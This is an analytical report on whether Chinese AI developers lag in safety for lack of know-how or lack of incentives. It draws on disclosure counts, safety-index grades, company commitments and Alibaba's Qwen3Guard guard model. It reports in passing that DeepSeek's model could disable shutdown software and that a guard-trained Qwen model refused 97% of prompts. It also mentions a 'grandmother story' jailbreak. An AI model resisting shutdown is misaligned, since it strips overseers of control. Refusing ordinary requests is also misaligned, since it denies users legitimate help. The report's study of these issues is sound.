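# Know-how or incentives: evidence on why Chinese AI developers fall short on safety

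## The two explanations and what each predicts

Chinese companies build many of the world's most widely downloaded AI models, but they publish far less about the safety of their models than the leading American laboratories do. Some outside tests also find weaker safeguards in the Chinese models. One explanation is that the companies lack the methods and skilled people needed for thorough safety work. The other is that they could already do much more but have too little reason to. Governments and researchers abroad would respond differently depending on which is right, but much of the evidence cited for one explanation fits the other almost as well.

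### The developers and the shortfall

Nine companies matter most. Four are large technology groups with many other businesses: Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models; ByteDance, which owns TikTok; Tencent; and the search company Baidu. The other five are start-ups. DeepSeek, from Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025, when its R1 model caused the chipmaker Nvidia to lose more market value in one day than any US company ever had. The others are Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models; Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), which makes the GLM series; MiniMax; and StepFun.

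Most of them release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford brief, found that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, a site for sharing such models, in the year to August 2025, compared with 15.8% for American developers. According to the same brief, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have tight computing budgets and concentrate on one flagship model, while Alibaba can draw on its cloud business. The start-ups have more money than they used to, though. Z.ai raised $558 million and MiniMax $619 million when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, according to *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races* (Zhao, 2026). Z.ai raised about $4 billion more that summer, according to *The Chinese lab getting serious about AI safety* (2026), in the newsletter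 Inferential Gap.

The safety shortfall is the gap between Chinese developers and the developers that do the most in safety testing, safeguards and disclosure. Testing means looking for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour, preferably before release. Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests and using guard models, which are separate, usually smaller models that check another model's inputs or outputs and flag harmful ones. Disclosure means publishing the results, often in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and protections.

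A company can fall short on one of these and do better on another. The research firm SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of 857 releases by the nine companies, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), but the companies may have run other tests in private. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that a Chinese safety group found stronger controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier versions, but the model could still disable software meant to shut it down.

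The comparison is with the developers that do most on safety because American developers vary widely. The podcast host Nathan Labenz, who spent two weeks in China in July 2026, concluded in The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost alone, and that without them much of the reported difference between the countries would disappear. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to DeepSeek, the American company xAI and the French company Mistral. An explanation of the shortfall specific to China therefore has to account for why xAI and Mistral did as badly.

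### Know-how and incentives

A developer has a know-how gap when it falls short on safety because it lacks methods, skills, tools or trained people. It has an incentive gap when it falls short because it has too little legal, commercial, political or reputational reason to apply the methods available to it.

Published methods spread easily, unlike some other kinds of know-how. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, has been described in published papers for years, and any competent team can follow them. There is also little sign that Chinese engineers miss such papers. Labenz reports that a large Chinese technology company runs an AI agent that reads American safety discussions and files a daily summary. Ignorance of published work is the least plausible version of the know-how explanation in 2026.

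Tacit skill spreads through people and covers what papers leave out, such as how to write test questions that catch a real hazard, how to tell whether a model cannot do something or is not trying, and how to stop a model from refusing a chemistry student's questions along with a poisoner's. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) that technical research on frontier safety has deep roots in the United States and is newer in China. Julia Chen, who writes Inferential Gap and has spent most of a career in China's AI sector (according to Roots of Progress' *Julia Chen*), adds that China has few mature organisations that test other companies' models. Chen also notes that Western groups are warier of working with Z.ai because the US government put it on the Entity List, a register of companies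 subject to trade restrictions, in 2025. Newcomers can build tacit skill, but they need time and the right colleagues.

Some safety testing also requires knowledge that governments restrict. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a tester has to know what a dangerously good answer looks like. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) point out in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities involve sensitive national-security information, which cooperation between rivals could leak. A company without government partners or specialists has few ways of getting this information, however motivated it is.

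The incentives come from law, customers, state priorities and reputation. China's AI rules focus on content and on services open to the public. They do not require tests for frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, chiefly through cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. California's and New York's frontier-model laws apply only above a training threshold of 10^26 computing operations, and Chen writes in Inferential Gap that no known Chinese model had reached it as of May 2026. The European Union's AI Act is more likely to have an effect. Chen expected several Chinese companies to hurry to meet its requirements for general-purpose models with systemic risk before enforcement began in August 2026, though it was unclear which Chinese models the requirements covered and which companies valued the European market enough to comply.

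Customers also put little pressure on developers. People choose open-weight models for their price and flexibility, and the developer cannot see what they do with them afterwards. Chen reports that staff at Chinese laboratories often hold whoever deploys a model responsible for its misuse. A developer that holds this view has little commercial reason to spend much on safeguards that users can remove cheaply.

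Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political discourse, argues that state priorities mostly work against safety. The State Council, China's cabinet, wants AI to reach 70% penetration of the economy and society within two years, and open release has been part of national strategy since 2021, so a safety measure that made models less accessible would conflict with official policy. But Labenz points out that in 2023 the government kept companies from launching chatbots for roughly six months while officials wrote standards, which shows that the state can delay commercial plans when it chooses to. Labenz also heard signs that setting standards is settled as the government's job, so a company that published its own safety framework might seem to overstep. If that is right, the lack of a framework is weak evidence that a company couldn't write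 one.

According to Chen, reputation is also a weaker incentive in China. In the English-speaking world, philanthropists have funded a network of safety researchers and advocates, and a laboratory with a poor record can expect public criticism and trouble hiring. China has no equivalent. An outside safety evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 drew little Chinese press coverage and no response from the company. Chen still thinks publicity can work, and cites TikTok, which changed its content policies after bad headlines abroad.

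Beliefs about risk are hard to assign to either explanation. In surveys, 83% of people in China see more benefits than drawbacks in AI, against 42% in the United States. Chen describes Chinese researchers who consider talk of catastrophe far-fetched, but warns that the sample was small. A developer that doubts the danger will see little benefit in guarding against it, even if its engineers know how. Chen suspects that many of these views are instinctive, because people who work exhausting hours on the next model have no time to study the arguments. If so, these developers lack an incentive to guard against the risk because they know too little about it.

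The two explanations also become harder to tell apart over time. A company that badly wants tacit skill can hire people who have it, train its staff or pay consultants, so a know-how gap that lasts for many years in a rich company starts to look like an incentive gap. Restricted knowledge is the exception, since money alone does not buy it. Z.ai now has money to spend, and its co-founder promised in July 2026 to commit resources on the order of ten billion yuan (about $1.5 billion) to interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Chen names two early tests of whether such signals turn into sustained action: how much Z.ai discloses about its safety evaluations when it releases the weights of GLM-5.3, and whether it begins hiring substantially for interpretability.

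### Why it matters for sharing safety methods

If the shortfall is mostly a know-how gap, giving Chinese developers test designs, tools and training would shrink it. If it is mostly an incentive gap, they would leave most of that material unused. The distinction matters in practice because much safety knowledge also makes models more capable, which complicates sharing it.

The usual precedent for sharing safety technology is the permissive action link, which prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. In the early 1960s the United States shared its basic designs with the Soviet Union, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) explains why sharing AI safety methods is harder. Training on human feedback makes a model better at following instructions, whatever they are. An evaluation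 that measures skill at cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to carry them out. Interpretability research has in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to developers short of chips. Better control could also tempt a government to use AI in riskier settings. American officials declined to give Pakistan these links partly because they feared it would then keep its nuclear weapons at higher readiness.

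RAND would keep engagement mostly to non-technical subjects such as incident reporting and risk-management procedures. It concedes that skilled Chinese researchers would probably find most of the same techniques anyway, but argues that even a lead of some months could matter. Sheehan is more willing to share. For example, Sheehan thinks a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable is worth sharing even with an adversary. Where technical exchange looks too risky, Sheehan would move the talks to general approaches to testing.

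But a favourable ratio assumes that the recipient uses the safety part. A developer with a pure incentive gap would have good reason to take the 2 percent capability gain and little reason to put resources into the 25 percent safety gain. Which methods are worth sharing therefore depends on the size of the incentive gap, and a technique that is worth sharing under the know-how explanation may not be under the incentive explanation.

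Sheehan's proposal for talks between the two governments also separates know-how from incentives. An American official who hears that China takes some risk "very seriously" cannot just believe it, but over several meetings it becomes fairly clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and about guardrails. Officials can learn about know-how this way, but they learn less about whether anyone will act. Sheehan expects domestic self-interest to decide that in both countries, and would walk away if China offered safety work only as a concession in return for looser chip controls.

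Pressure is the natural remedy for an incentive gap. Chen suggests applying it through foreign rules that make compliance a condition of market access, above all the European Union's AI Act, and through independent tests that draw publicity. However, Chen does not choose between pressure and help, and a simple calculation shows why.

### A rule for when a developer adopts a measure

Suppose a developer considers each safety measure separately (a filter, say, or a test for cyberattack skills) and adopts it if its benefit to the company, B, exceeds its cost, C:

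adopt if B > C

Know-how lowers C because a team that already has working code and an experienced colleague needs less time and makes fewer mistakes. Incentives raise B because a legal duty, a demanding customer or the threat of bad publicity makes the measure worth more to the company.

For example, a developer will not adopt a safety measure with a benefit of B = 2 and a cost of C = 5, in arbitrary units. If foreign researchers share their methods and the cost falls to 3, the developer still won't adopt it, because the benefit is only 2. If a new regulation instead raises the benefit to 4 but no one shares methods, the developer still won't adopt it, because the cost is 5. The developer adopts the measure only if both happen, so that B = 4 and C = 3.

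The sharing programme and the regulation were both necessary, and neither was enough alone. Someone who had seen only the sharing programme would wrongly rule out know-how as a cause, and someone who had seen only the regulation would wrongly rule out incentives. It therefore makes no sense to ask what percentage of the shortfall is due to each cause.

What a developer needs depends on where it starts. A developer with B = 4 and C = 5 needs only the shared methods. One that already has the skill, with B = 2 and C = 3, needs only the regulation. Large companies may well start from different values of B and C than start-ups, because they have more staff and more to lose from a scandal, so a comparison between Alibaba and StepFun cannot by itself show which of the two advantages mattered.

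Know-how is also only part of C. Scarce computing power is one rival or contributing cause. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, limited access to leading chips holds back safety evaluation as well as training and everyday use. Safety checks can need a lot of computing, and Chen cites a figure of up to 16% of the total on some OpenAI launches. Price competition is another, since Chinese open-weight models sell partly on being cheap, enough to erode the commercial edge of the big US laboratories according to *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Thin margins leave less money for testing. From outside, it is hard to tell an engineer who knows how to do safety work but cannot get the chips from one whose employer does not care about safety.

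Z.ai signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, but by the February 2025 deadline an independent tracker had found no evidence that it had carried out any of the five main parts. In August 2026, however, it delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 to test the model's protections against use in cyberattacks. To Chen's knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese developer had staged a release explicitly for safety reasons. In Inferential Gap, Chen gives several reasons for the change. Growing evidence of dangerous abilities, some of it in Z.ai's own coding agents, had probably increased worries about legal and reputational risk, which raises B. The company's stock market listing had brought in money, which makes any given C easier to bear. Both happened within about a year, so it is unclear from this episode which one made the difference.

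### Four tests

The explanations do come apart in places. The table sets out what each would lead one to expect if it were the main cause.

| Test | Mainly a know-how gap | Mainly an incentive gap |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Developers are slow with methods that take skill, and quick once someone publishes usable code or a ready-made guard model | Developers leave free, easy methods unused for a long time, and are quick with any that help sales or satisfy a regulator |
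| Response to criticism and regulation | Little changes at first, and early attempts are clumsy, because skill takes time to build | The specific fault disappears quickly, through methods that were available all along, and other faults remain |
| Distance between research and products | Good safety research is scarce, and products are about as safe as the research allows | Good research exists, sometimes inside the same company, and does not reach the products |
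| Frontier-risk evaluations without outside pressure | Developers start them unprompted as methods and people become available, with uneven quality | Few or none appear until a law, an incident or a public embarrassment gives a reason |

Every row has complications. Speed of adoption is measured by the adoption lag, the time between a method's publication and its first documented use in a developer's released model. A company that uses a method without disclosing it will therefore appear slower to adopt it than it was.

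Criticism is hard to interpret as evidence because it can affect both know-how and incentives. A critic who publishes a failure often publishes the test prompts too, and sometimes a fix, which makes the problem easier to solve just as the bad press gives the developer more reason to solve it. Colville criticised DeepSeek and Alibaba because, in late 2025, an old trick still worked on their models, in which the user wraps a dangerous request in a story about a grandmother. OpenAI had closed that loophole long before. Since the weakness was public knowledge, this is some evidence for the incentives explanation. But closing the loophole without making the model useless for innocent stories takes some of the tacit skill described above, and Colville's tests cannot show how much of it the companies had.

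When comparing published research with released products, it matters who did the research. Labenz found that Chinese safety work is done largely in universities. An excellent paper from Tsinghua University in Beijing shows that the skill exists in China, but not that Tencent's engineers have it. It is more informative when a company's own staff publish a method and the company then ships a model without it.

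Frontier-risk evaluations test whether a model has capabilities or tendencies that could lead to severe harm. Restricted knowledge easily explains a lack of tests for biological weapons. It is a weaker explanation for a lack of cyberattack tests, because public benchmarks exist, such as CyberGym, which measures how well a model finds and confirms software vulnerabilities. It is hard to establish that a company acted without outside pressure, since these companies now follow American debates closely and always face some pressure, but one can check the order of events.

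### How much an observation is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how well an observation distinguishes between the two explanations. It is the probability of the observation under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The numbers below are invented to show the method.

Suppose a developer adds a safeguard within weeks of a public scandal, using a technique published two years earlier. Suppose also that the probability of this is 0.6 if incentives are the main cause and 0.2 if lack of know-how is. The event is then three times as likely under the incentives explanation, so seeing it should triple the odds a person gives that explanation. Even odds would become 3 to 1, a probability of 75%, and odds of 1 to 4 would become 3 to 4, or about 43%.

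Suppose a developer publishes no safety results with a new model. The probability of this might be, say, 0.8 if the developer has little reason to publish, and 0.7 if it lacks the skill to run tests worth publishing. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.14, which raises the probability of the incentive explanation from 50% to only 53%. The failure to publish may deserve criticism, but it is weak evidence about the cause because both explanations make it likely.

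This arithmetic considers only two explanations, but the adoption rule suggests a third, that both gaps are at work. If all three start out equally likely, and the quick fix after the scandal has a probability of 0.5 when both causes operate, the result is 46% for incentives alone, 38% for both together and 15% for know-how alone. The evidence still counts against a pure know-how gap, but the case for a pure incentive gap is much weaker than it seemed at 75%.

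Three independent observations with a ratio of 3 each would combine to 27 to 1, or 96%, but observations about Chinese developers are often not independent. A single management decision to publish nothing could produce a low count of published results, a missing system card and poor marks for transparency in an international index. Multiplying the three ratios would then count that decision three times. Each further observation should instead be weighed by how probable it is under each explanation, given what is already known. If a developer has published no results, a poor transparency grade is close to certain whatever the cause, perhaps 0.9 against 0.85, and it moves a probability of 75% only to 76%.

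## What Chinese developers publish about the safety of their models

The October 2026 count by SemiAnalysis is the broadest survey of Chinese safety disclosures. Of the 857 models that the nine developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, 31 (3.6%) had a published safety result for that specific model. Nine (1.1%) had one by launch day, China Economic Review reports, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all.

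### What SemiAnalysis counted

Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on the Russian security site SecurityLab, explains that a release counted only if someone had published concrete results for that version of the model. The results could concern harmful answers, ways around the model's restrictions, privacy, refusals or dangerous abilities. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not qualify.

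Developers published results for another 16 models after release, with a median delay of 42 days and a longest delay of 349. Together with the nine at launch, these account for 25 of the 31 models, so the timing of the other six is unclear. The figures of 31 and 813 add up to 844, which leaves 13 releases that may have come with some safety material SemiAnalysis could not match to a particular model.

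The nine results at launch were also narrow. According to Antipov, four dealt with how the model behaves and three with its abilities in cyberattacks or biology, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came closest to a proper assessment of such abilities. About 95% of all releases have no published results. The figure is slightly lower, at 93%, for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but Antipov considers them the most conspicuous gap. Publishing results for only 7% of them is a very low rate for the companies' most capable products.

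A developer that publishes test results six weeks after release evidently had access to the tests, through its own staff or someone else's. It may have run them before launch and been slow to write them up, or run them only afterwards, too late to influence the decision to release. Either way, not knowing how to test is a poor explanation for the delays with these 16 models, although a shortage of staff or computing power could still explain why the testing came late.

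### Why the total is weak evidence

The total would be low whether developers lacked know-how or incentives, as the invented figures of 0.8 and 0.7 in the previous section illustrated. SemiAnalysis also counted only what is public.

A developer that runs serious safety tests but keeps the results to itself has the know-how and lacks a reason to publish. The LessWrong post *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* mentions an anonymous source who claims that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release and does not tell outsiders. The post puts the chance that DeepSeek runs state-of-the-art tests below one in five. This estimate does not rule out simpler tests, which would still be more than DeepSeek has shown the public.

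Chinese developers certainly do some private testing, because the law requires it. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes the required filing with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which includes a safety assessment report of more than 100 pages. Companies have made more than 6,000 filings. Alibaba has 67 products and algorithms on the register, and DeepSeek has three. The reports go to the regulator, so a company can do a good deal of safety paperwork and still have disclosed nothing by SemiAnalysis's count. But much of that paperwork concerns political and other forbidden content, so it is weak evidence that a company can test for frontier risk.

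Other results come out through third parties. In 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, invited companies to submit models for safety assessment. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, CAICT planned to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publicise the results. A company with a certificate may see little point in writing a system card as well, particularly if its customers are Chinese. Under SemiAnalysis's rule, a certificate without concrete results for a named version would not count.

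Developers also count model variants differently, which can distort comparisons of disclosure rates. One company may release a model family in ten sizes and versions, each with its own entry, while another releases a single flagship. If both test their best model and publish one report, the first has disclosed for 10% of its releases and the second for 100%, though they have done the same work. A large share of the 857 could be small or specialised variants for which no developer in any country would write a separate safety report. The count also starts in 2021, before OpenAI or anyone else routinely published system cards.

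The published figures include no matching count for American or European developers. Google and Meta also release many small variants, so the same counting rule might give them low percentages too. The 3.6% therefore shows that disclosure in China is rare, but it does not measure the safety shortfall.

### Large companies and start-ups

Differences among the Chinese companies are more useful. SemiAnalysis found that the four large companies (Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu) had disclosed results for 2% of their releases, and the five start-ups for 6.3%. Given the total of 31 disclosures, those percentages imply that the large companies disclosed results for about 11 of roughly 540 releases, and the start-ups for about 20 of roughly 320.

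Large companies have more engineers, computing power and money than start-ups, and some have had security departments for years. They should find it easier to run safety tests and write them up than a start-up that is putting all its resources into its next model. If they publish less, lack of skill is unlikely to be the main reason.

Differences in the number of variants could explain the start-ups' whole lead, though. The large companies would only need to release about three times as many variants per documented model as the start-ups do, which is quite possible for a company like Alibaba, which releases Qwen models in many sizes. Comparing only flagship models would settle the matter. Until someone does that, the start-ups' lead is mild evidence against the know-how explanation. It also doesn't clearly support any particular incentive, since start-ups may publish more because they want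 foreign developers and researchers to take them seriously, or just because they write longer technical reports.

DeepSeek is a cleaner case because its own releases can be compared. SemiAnalysis found safety documentation for its V3 model at launch, but none at launch for R1, which followed within weeks, or for V4 in 2026. The number of variants cannot explain this. DeepSeek could at least have repeated for R1 whatever it had done for V3. It may have been in a hurry or seen no benefit, and both are matters of incentive. A lack of know-how could explain the omission only if reasoning models raised new safety questions that DeepSeek did not know how to test.

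DeepSeek does disclose technical information, including some awkward facts. It has acknowledged, for instance, that some of the web pages it collected for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so its own model may have learned from them indirectly. Reviewers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, who examined the company's disclosures in the *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, still wanted more detail, such as whether certain data came from DeepSeek's own crawling or from existing public datasets. DeepSeek therefore has writers and a habit of publishing, but it seems to publish about safety less often.

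### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, grades nine Chinese and Western companies on 37 indicators in six areas in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its staff collected public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent every company a 35-question survey. Seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then averaged the six areas, counting an A as 4.0, a C as 2.0 and an F as 0.

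The table gives overall grades from the last two editions, and grades in three of the areas from the latest one.

| Company | Country | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- |
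| Meta | US | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | D | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D |
| xAI | US | D | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one full grade. Labenz's impression that OpenAI and Anthropic raise the American average almost alone is roughly right if Google DeepMind is added to the list. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the difference falls by a little under half, to 0.59. Without Google DeepMind as well, it falls to about 0.25.

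xAI and Mistral are important for the choice between explanations. xAI has a great deal of money and recruits from the same pool of engineers as OpenAI. Mistral works in the European Union, which has the most developed AI safety law. Neither is cut off from Western safety research, yet reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and they found that Mistral's leaders consistently play down frontier risk. Low motivation is a natural explanation for both. This does not show that DeepSeek has the same problem, but it does show that a company can do this badly without any of the obstacles peculiar to China, such as distance from the main research networks or American trade restrictions.

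The Chinese companies get much worse grades for what they publish than for how their models perform. All three got an F in risk assessment, which covers the tests a company runs or commissions, and the reviewers found little to assess. In current harms, which draws largely on outside benchmarks and documented incidents, Z.ai and Alibaba got a C-, a third of a grade below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. One reviewer found Alibaba's benchmark results stronger than expected.

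That pattern fits companies that do more safety work than they disclose, but it has another partial cause. According to the institute, documented real-world harms lowered the grades of companies that otherwise did well on benchmarks. Reviewers pointed to Meta's record on children's safety and to lawsuits over self-harm and deaths involving OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's products. One of the lawsuits alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards over time. Z.ai and Alibaba might be further behind the leaders if the area measured only benchmark performance.

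The institute concedes the main weakness of its method, which is that reviewers have trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice because companies control what they disclose. The Chinese companies' low grades in risk assessment and the low SemiAnalysis total are therefore largely the same observation. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long argued for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. A panel less worried about catastrophe might have put more weight on ordinary content safety, where Chinese companies do better.

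The Future of Life Institute tried to keep reviewers for its *AI Safety Index* from marking Chinese companies down for working under a different system. It gave them a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each area and pointed out that Chinese companies make few voluntary commitments partly because the state expects to set the requirements. In the December 2025 edition, reviewers praised some practices that Chinese rules require, such as labelling AI-generated content and assessing a service's security before it opens to the public. The 2026 edition is more critical, and attributes the Chinese companies' ratings largely to their regulatory environment "rather than independent safety leadership". This criticism also means that the companies did the work where a rule gave them a reason to.

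Of the three Chinese companies, only Z.ai answered the survey. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and neither did Mistral or xAI, although xAI had answered for every earlier edition. Answering a questionnaire takes no special know-how, so the missing responses are weak evidence that incentives are the problem. Z.ai gained little by answering, since it scored only 0.01 higher than Alibaba.

### Promises and what followed

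Companies have also made public promises, which give a more definite standard than a reviewer's judgement. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to define what level of risk would be intolerable and how the company would keep its models below that level. Z.ai was the only Chinese company among the sixteen.

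Seven of the nine companies in the institute's index signed the Seoul commitments. By June 2026, five of the seven (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had published safety frameworks, but China's Z.ai and France's Mistral had not. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, had not published frameworks either.

The five developers that kept the promise also faced approaching American and European legal deadlines, which the institute connects with their newer and fuller frameworks. Mistral does not fit a purely legal explanation well, because it is based in the EU and had still published nothing, but enforcement of the EU's rules had not yet begun when the institute finished collecting evidence.

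The frameworks have also become weaker. According to the institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all softened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold, in some cases because competitors might not pause. That lowers the standard for judging a Chinese company and makes it less embarrassing to have no framework.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed AI Safety Commitments under the AI Industry Alliance of China, an industry body with close government ties. They promised to test their models for serious risks, be open about what the models can do, and set up internal structures for managing risk. The alliance renewed the commitments in 2025, but DeepSeek did not sign.

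The signatories' promise about internal structures has the best evidence of being kept. The index reviewers gave Z.ai and Alibaba slightly higher marks for having dedicated safety teams, and noted that Alibaba divides the work between its Qwen team and the company's security department. The record on openness is poorer. DeepSeek launched R1 without safety results within weeks of signing. However, Alibaba has been more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, Tencent has published a system card for its Hy4 model, and Z.ai published a safety note with GLM-5.3. Outsiders mostly cannot tell whether the signatories kept their promise to test, for the same reason that the SemiAnalysis total is hard to interpret.

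DeepSeek's missing signature in 2025 is weak evidence that incentives play a part. Signing takes no technical skill, so a company that lacked only know-how would probably sign and then struggle to deliver. But a company that knows it cannot deliver might also prefer not to promise, and DeepSeek has not said why it didn't sign.

The missing frameworks are better evidence, because writing one takes much less specialised knowledge than testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon, and there are plenty of published examples to copy. According to the LessWrong post, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a detailed framework, written with Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation. Z.ai could have adapted it with modest effort, and had promised to have its own framework by February 2025. It still had none in June 2026, which is hard to attribute to lack of skill. Z.ai may have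 seen no advantage in publishing one, or it may have thought that setting such standards was the government's job, a suggestion Labenz heard.

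## How fast open safety methods and guard models are adopted

Western laboratories and universities publish many of their safety methods, often with code or a finished model that anyone can use for free. How quickly Chinese developers adopt these methods helps show whether they lack know-how or incentives, because a developer that lacks only know-how has no reason to leave the easy ones unused. This section starts with guard models because they are among the cheapest safeguards to add and Alibaba has explained in detail how it built one.

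### How a guard model works

A guard model only labels a prompt or reply, for example as safe or unsafe. The surrounding software then blocks the text or lets it through. Meta published an early open example, *Llama Guard*, in 2023, and Google and Nvidia later released their own. Alibaba followed in September 2025 with Qwen3Guard, described in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

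Qwen3Guard sorts harmful content into eight categories: violence, non-violent crime such as hacking, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, and copyright violations. A ninth category applies only to prompts and covers attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. Instructions for making weapons come under violence, with no separate category for biological or chemical weapons. The guard labels each text safe, unsafe or controversial, where "controversial" means that some services would want to block the text and others would not.

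The Qwen team collected about 1.19 million training examples, of which 41% were prompts and 59% replies. Chinese accounts for 27% of them and English for 22%. People labelled some, and language models generated many others. The team paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of the same form, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard model would not learn to treat the words "how to make" as a sign of harm. Models with safety training rarely write harmful replies, so the team got harmful replies from a model that had not yet had that training. Several Qwen models then voted on the labels, and their votes agreed closely with a small set of human judgements.

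To find the controversial cases, the team split the data in half. On each half, it trained a strict guard model and a lenient one by changing the proportion of safe to unsafe examples, then used both to classify the other half. It labeled a text controversial when the two models classified it differently.

Qwen3Guard comes in two versions. One takes a complete prompt or reply and outputs a safety verdict, the category of harm, and whether the reply was a refusal. The other, Qwen3Guard-Stream, checks a reply while the main model is still writing it. The user's prompt goes to the main model and the guard at the same time, and the service can stop the conversation at that point. If the conversation continues, the guard classifies each token (a word or part of a word) as it appears, and flags the reply when two tokens in a row are rated unsafe or controversial.

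To train the streaming version, the team needed examples that show where a reply turns harmful. They had several models continue each harmful reply from every point in the text. If at least 85% of the continuations from a point were unsafe or controversial, and another model classified the text so far as unsafe, the team marked that point as the start of the harm. In about 86% of 813 test replies, the guard's first flag fell in the sentence that human annotators had chosen. It was less reliable on the long, untidy reasoning that some models produce before they answer, where it caught the harm within 128 tokens in about two-thirds of cases.

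Both versions cover 119 languages and dialects and come in sizes of 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the flagship models they would protect. The licence allows commercial use.

### Missed harms and false alarms

A guard can let harmful text through or block harmless text, and reducing one error usually increases the other. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard catches, and precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Researchers often combine the two in the F1 score:

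F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 prompts are harmful. A guard that flags 150 prompts, 90 of them harmful, has a recall of 90%, a precision of 60% and an F1 score of 0.72. A stricter guard that flags 300 prompts, 98 of them harmful, has a recall of 98%, but a precision of only 33% and an F1 score of 0.49. A company that fears losing customers to false alarms would choose the first guard, and one that fears a penalty for every harmful prompt it misses would choose the second.

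Qwen3Guard labels some texts "controversial" and lets the operator choose whether to count them as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). Neither mode scores higher on every benchmark, because the benchmarks' makers drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places. On ToxicChat, a set of English prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 82.8 out of 100 in loose mode and 68.9 in strict mode. On Aegis, another set of English prompts, it scores 76.0 in loose mode and 91.4 in strict mode.

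Alibaba's headline scores somewhat overstate how well its guard models perform. The largest model averages 90.0 on seven sets of English prompts, against 87.0 for the best rival, PolyGuard, but this average uses whichever mode did better on each set, while an operator has to pick one. In either mode alone the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. On English replies, the model leads even in strict mode alone, averaging 83.6 against 79.9 for the best rival.

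Alibaba's Qwen3Guard leads by about 17 points on Chinese prompts, 85.1 to 68.4. Most of that lead comes from Alibaba's own test set on politically sensitive topics, where the largest Qwen3Guard scores 88.6 and no rival reaches 50. Without that set, the lead is about 5 points. Alibaba is clearly good at building guard models, and its advantage is greatest on the kind of content that Chinese regulators care about most.

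The Qwen team also used Qwen3Guard to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, by rewarding answers that the guard judged safe. The trained model was safe on practically every test prompt but refused 97% of them. The team then changed the reward to also favour helpful answers and penalise refusals. With this reward, training raised the share of safe answers from 65% to 98% and cut refusals from 13% to 5%, as measured by WildGuard, a guard model from outside Alibaba. A large Qwen model was a stricter judge and rated 87% of answers safe. The training used about 20,000 examples and lowered the model's scores on tests of maths, coding and science by at most five points.

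Preventing excessive refusals is one of the tacit skills that might explain a know-how gap, and Alibaba evidently had a workable method by autumn 2025. It released a safer version of Qwen3-4B as a separate download, Qwen3-4B-SafeRL, and kept the ordinary model available.

### How long adoption took

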